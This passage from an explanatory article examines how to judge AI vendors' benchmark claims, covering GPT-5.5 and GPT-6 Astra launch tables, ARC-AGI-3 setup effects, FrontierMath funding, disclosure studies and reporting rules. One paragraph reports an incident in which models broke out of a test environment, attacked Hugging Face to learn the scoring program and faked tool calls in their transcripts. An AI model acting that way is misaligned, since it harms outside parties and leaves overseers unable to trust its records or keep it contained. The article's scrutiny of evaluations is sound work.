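OpenAI ran its own models at an effort setting called "xhigh" and warns, as it does for Astra, that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. One of the most impressive achievements on the page, a new proof about Ramsey numbers in combinatorics, came from an internal version of the model with custom software, so it is weak evidence about the product. In two rows on very long documents, the Claude figure is for the older Opus 4.6. The safety results need the same care because, in the system card, OpenAI generally treats results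 for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra parallel computing, and tests Pro separately only in certain cases.

Tools and computing budget affect scores. GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 52.2% with them. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the Pro version scored 90.1% and the standard version 84.4%, but Pro costs six times as much per token. Extra computing doesn't always help. On GDPval, Pro scored slightly lower than the standard version (82.3% against 84.9%). The tables do not give the number of attempts per task.

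OpenAI explains where its rivals' scores came from in only a few cases, such as a tool-use test that Scale AI ran. The note about "xhigh" covers only OpenAI's models, so readers don't know how much effort Claude and Gemini were allowed. The footnotes for the GPT-6 Astra launch in September were more informative. They disclosed that OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, with its own GPT-5.4 as the judge. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5 instead. Without these footnotes, readers would not know that the 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 is partly based on Opus 5's answers.

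The fifth check, for missing tests, mostly involves counting. Thirteen of the 37 rows have no score for either rival. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* also warns that such gaps limit comparison. Some gaps have a good reason. For example, OpenAI left out other companies' results on the telecom part of τ²-bench because those companies had adjusted the prompts and OpenAI had not.

The choice of rows for the summary at the top of the page has a larger effect on the impression readers get.

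| Part of the launch page | Rows with a rival's score | Rows in which GPT-5.5 leads |
|---|---|---|
| Summary table | 8 | 7 |
| Remaining rows | 16 | 6 |

The count leaves out the Pro versions. GPT-5.5's rivals did better in the rows that the summary omits, so someone who read only the summary would think GPT-5.5 beat them at nearly everything. One of these rows is SWE-Bench Pro, on which Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. OpenAI did publish these less flattering figures, so anyone who reads to the end can correct the impression.

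None of the scores is published with a margin of error. The percentages for the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, suggest that GPT-5.5 solved 17 of 48 problems, Opus 4.7 solved 11 and Gemini solved 8. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus is 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 18, so it could be due to chance. Its lead over Gemini is 18.8 points, just above the margin of about 17.

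Chance is a less likely explanation for Opus's lead on SWE-Bench Pro, because with 731 tasks the margin of error on the 5.7-point gap is about 5 points. The problem there is leakage. OpenAI marks that row with an asterisk and notes that labs have seen signs of memorization. In a footnote to its own launch announcement, Anthropic states that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds when it leaves out problems that show such signs. The blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, objects that Anthropic published neither the list of flagged problems nor the score without them, and concludes that the lead over GPT-5.5 is not real. That conclusion goes too far, because the footnote concerns two of Anthropic's own models and so neither supports nor refutes a lead over OpenAI's. OpenAI later found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, which is a further reason not to choose between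 the models based on this row.

The page has no task-by-task results either, but outsiders can partly make up for that by rerunning public benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, did so for the previous model, GPT-5.4, and reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's figures using OpenAI's own coding software. This is good evidence that OpenAI reports such scores accurately, though a reproducible score may still include memorized answers.

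### Tests that exist only inside the company

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat Expert-SWE (Internal), a coding test in the summary table. OpenAI estimates that its tasks take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, and OpenAI gives no scores for rivals. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone vetted it. If the two models' results were independent, the test would need about 750 tasks for the 4.6-point difference to exceed its margin of error. At 20 hours each, those tasks would take a person around 15,000 hours, so the test is probably much smaller. Repeated runs and a paired comparison could reduce the number needed, but OpenAI does not say whether it used them.

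Besides OpenAI's internal tests, Ganhotra lists an internal coding evaluation from Anthropic, which compared Opus 4.7 only with Anthropic's previous model, and CursorBench, from the coding-software company Cursor. Privacy is one advantage of internal tests. A company can also choose tasks that resemble its own engineers' work, and a developer can track its progress from model to model. But a buyer can't tell whether the developer tuned the model for the test, or whether a rival would have done better.

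### How much the setup matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The benchmark's maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize, gives every model the same simple interface.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the benchmark's interface understated what OpenAI's models could do. The interface discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the model the same but changed both settings, retaining the reasoning and summarizing old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and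 it produced about a sixth as much text.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each effort setting.

| Effort setting | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
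| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest effort with the adapted setup than at the highest effort with the standard one. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%. It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

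OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that only Astra had the adapted setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that TNW's launch coverage missed this. The comparison with Claude is even less reliable. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% when run with that software. Strands Agents was advertising its own product, but its result suggests that much of Astra's 70-point lead over Opus came from the setup.

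The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted setup is closer to what a customer would get by using OpenAI's recommended settings. A customer whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect something nearer the lower score, regardless of the score in the launch table.

The effort setting matters too, because OpenAI reports the best score at any effort. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that a draft for journalists listed 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gave a figure above 99.9%. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scores 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI probably just switched to the higher score.

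Forlini also compared archived copies of the page and found that other figures had changed within hours. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2% and later went back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and OpenAI's page has since returned to 87.8%. The percentages suggest a test of 41 problems, so the largest change would be only four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favored Anthropic's models, which makes simple manipulation a less likely explanation. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that the system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, so readers can't judge whether chance explains the change in that rate. A buyer who relies on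 a launch table should save a dated copy.

### OpenAI, Epoch AI and FrontierMath

The maker of a benchmark may also depend on a company whose models it tests. Epoch AI built FrontierMath from new, unpublished problems so that models could not have been trained on them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had apparently told Epoch AI not to reveal this until the day of the announcement. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that many of the academics who contributed problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

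Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though not to a separate held-out set. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the material it had. Nothing published shows that it broke this promise, but the secrecy gave outsiders a reason to check, and they had no way to do so.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, 15 points below OpenAI's own result. OpenAI had used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems and Epoch AI one with 290, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance does not explain it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more powerful surrounding software or more computing power, or that the two sets of problems might differ in difficulty. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, because it was tuned for use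 in products and ran with less computing power.

Computing probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's Mark Chen said at the December announcement that the 25% came from aggressive computing settings. The figure may well have been accurate for that model and that amount of computing, but a buyer who applied the first and third checks would have had reason not to expect it from the product. The funding raises a separate problem because it affects who saw the test. A buyer should ask for the score on problems the developer has never had.

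### How much developers disclose

Angulo and colleagues measured how often published documents contain the details these checks need. They gave two coders who had not helped design the study 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 papers introducing benchmarks and 9 third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document, so that a long system card and a short report would be treated equally. After three exclusions, 38 documents remained.

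To count as fully reporting its test budget, a document had to identify the test setup and give at least two of four further details: the setup's version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the tester chose among them. Five of the 38 documents (13%) did so, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 6% to 27%. None of the 12 system cards qualified, although all contained some of the information. Angulo and colleagues attribute this partly to space, since a system card covers dozens of evaluations. The rule about the first score may also have missed tests that the same card described better later.

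The coders often disagreed. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items they coded, with a median of 0.21. Some of these values are low because nearly every document lacked the information, the same effect that gave the shop's reviewers a negative kappa with 90% agreement. But this doesn't explain why the coders gave the same verdict on test budgets for only 48% of documents. For 11 documents, one coder accepted the description of the setup and the other did not, and a study author resolved all 11 as partial. The 13% therefore depends on how strict the standard is. The broader finding that 92% of documents mention something about the budget, but few give enough detail to repeat the test, is more reliable.

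### Reporting standards and legal duties

Several organizations have listed what a complete description should contain. STREAM, a 2025 standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for the prompts, tools, surrounding software, sampling method, computing limits, number of runs and confidence intervals. It has no requirement on contamination, a gap that Angulo and colleagues designed their disclosure form to fill. Developers can enter false information on the form, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not verify the entries.

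The US standards agency NIST has issued voluntary guidance on benchmark testing in two documents. In 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published guidance on cheating in agent evaluations. It distinguishes finding the answer during a test, which isolating the model helps prevent, from exploiting the scoring program, which has to be fixed by improving that program. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations that covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

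Most legal duties concern safety, not the scores vendors publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as will New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results, mainly for regulators. Consumer law prohibits deceptive advertising, which can include a misleading score. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, though CBS News reported that it had asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A business customer may get more protection from its contract, which can specify the exact model version and a test the model must pass.

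### What outside testers can see

Outside testers can examine the evidence behind a vendor's account and reach a different conclusion. After the July 2026 incident, in which models broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. OpenAI had first reported that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the models attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They also found that even raw outputs, the last of the eight checks, are not always reliable evidence. They estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the record showed a different command from the one that ran.

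Angulo and colleagues acknowledge limits to their investigation. It covered one week of the models' behavior, relied on OpenAI for technical details of the attack and used AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI removed some details before publication. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. None of this shows that their conclusions are wrong, and they contradicted OpenAI on an important point.

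Longer arrangements followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

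The right to publish without a veto matters most, because a vendor that could block bad reports would leave buyers with only the good ones. A delay can also hurt buyers, many of whom choose a model in the weeks after launch. A handful of people are unlikely to rerun dozens of benchmarks for every new model, so buyers will still depend on the developer for most of the figures in a launch table.

### The case for letting vendors test

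Developers can do some tests that nobody else can, because they have the model before its release, when they can still change it or stop the launch if a result is bad. They can also afford more testing. ARC Prize's 12 runs of one model, Astra, on one benchmark cost about $359,000 in total, covering six effort settings in two setups.

Safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to test a model. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science tests because those models refuse most of the questions. It tested its own model's hacking ability without the usual safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone got around them. Developers may also know better how to run their own models. OpenAI noticed that the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup was discarding its model's reasoning, and a neutral tester might have attributed the low score to the model.

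The strongest argument for vendor testing is that the developer has access to the training data and can search it for copies of the test. This helps a buyer only if the developer publishes what it finds. For the scores that Angulo and colleagues' coders examined, none of the 12 system cards mentioned a check for direct contamination.

### From a score to a purchase

The more ambitious a claim about a model, the more evidence it needs from outside the launch table.

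| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This version scored X in this setup | The version, setup, budget and number of tasks, with individual results or a successful rerun |
| It beats a rival | The same tasks, comparable setups and budgets, and a gap larger than the margin of error |
| It has the ability | Similar results on several different tests, after checks for leakage and faulty tasks |
| It will do the buyer's task | A trial on the buyer's own material, with the buyer's settings and standards |
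| It is safe | Attempts to provoke failures in the complete system, outside review, and monitoring once it is in use |

Suppose the shop reads that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, which OpenAI describes as a test of complex customer-service work. OpenAI gives useful detail about the setup, including that it used the original prompts and that GPT-4.1 played the customer. The shop can reasonably accept the score for that setup, but it can't conclude that GPT-5.5 beats Claude or Gemini, because the row has no figures for them.

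Showing that GPT-5.5 is good at customer service in general would require results from other industries and from human customers, who may be angrier or less clear than GPT-4.1. The shop doesn't need to show that. If its staff find the model's replies to a few hundred of its own emails acceptable, that is better evidence for its purpose than any general benchmark could give. A rival model may work as well for less money, so the shop should run the same trial on both.

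Safety is harder to establish, because the failures that matter may be rare and depend on the whole system. In OpenAI's internal test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved unsafely in 22.0% of cases by itself and 4.3% with an automatic reviewer checking its actions. The lower figure doesn't apply to a buyer who runs the model without that reviewer. Even a perfect result leaves some risk. If the shop sends 300 randomly chosen emails to the model and none of the replies reveals another customer's personal data, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean 100 leaks a month for a shop that answers 10,000 emails a month.
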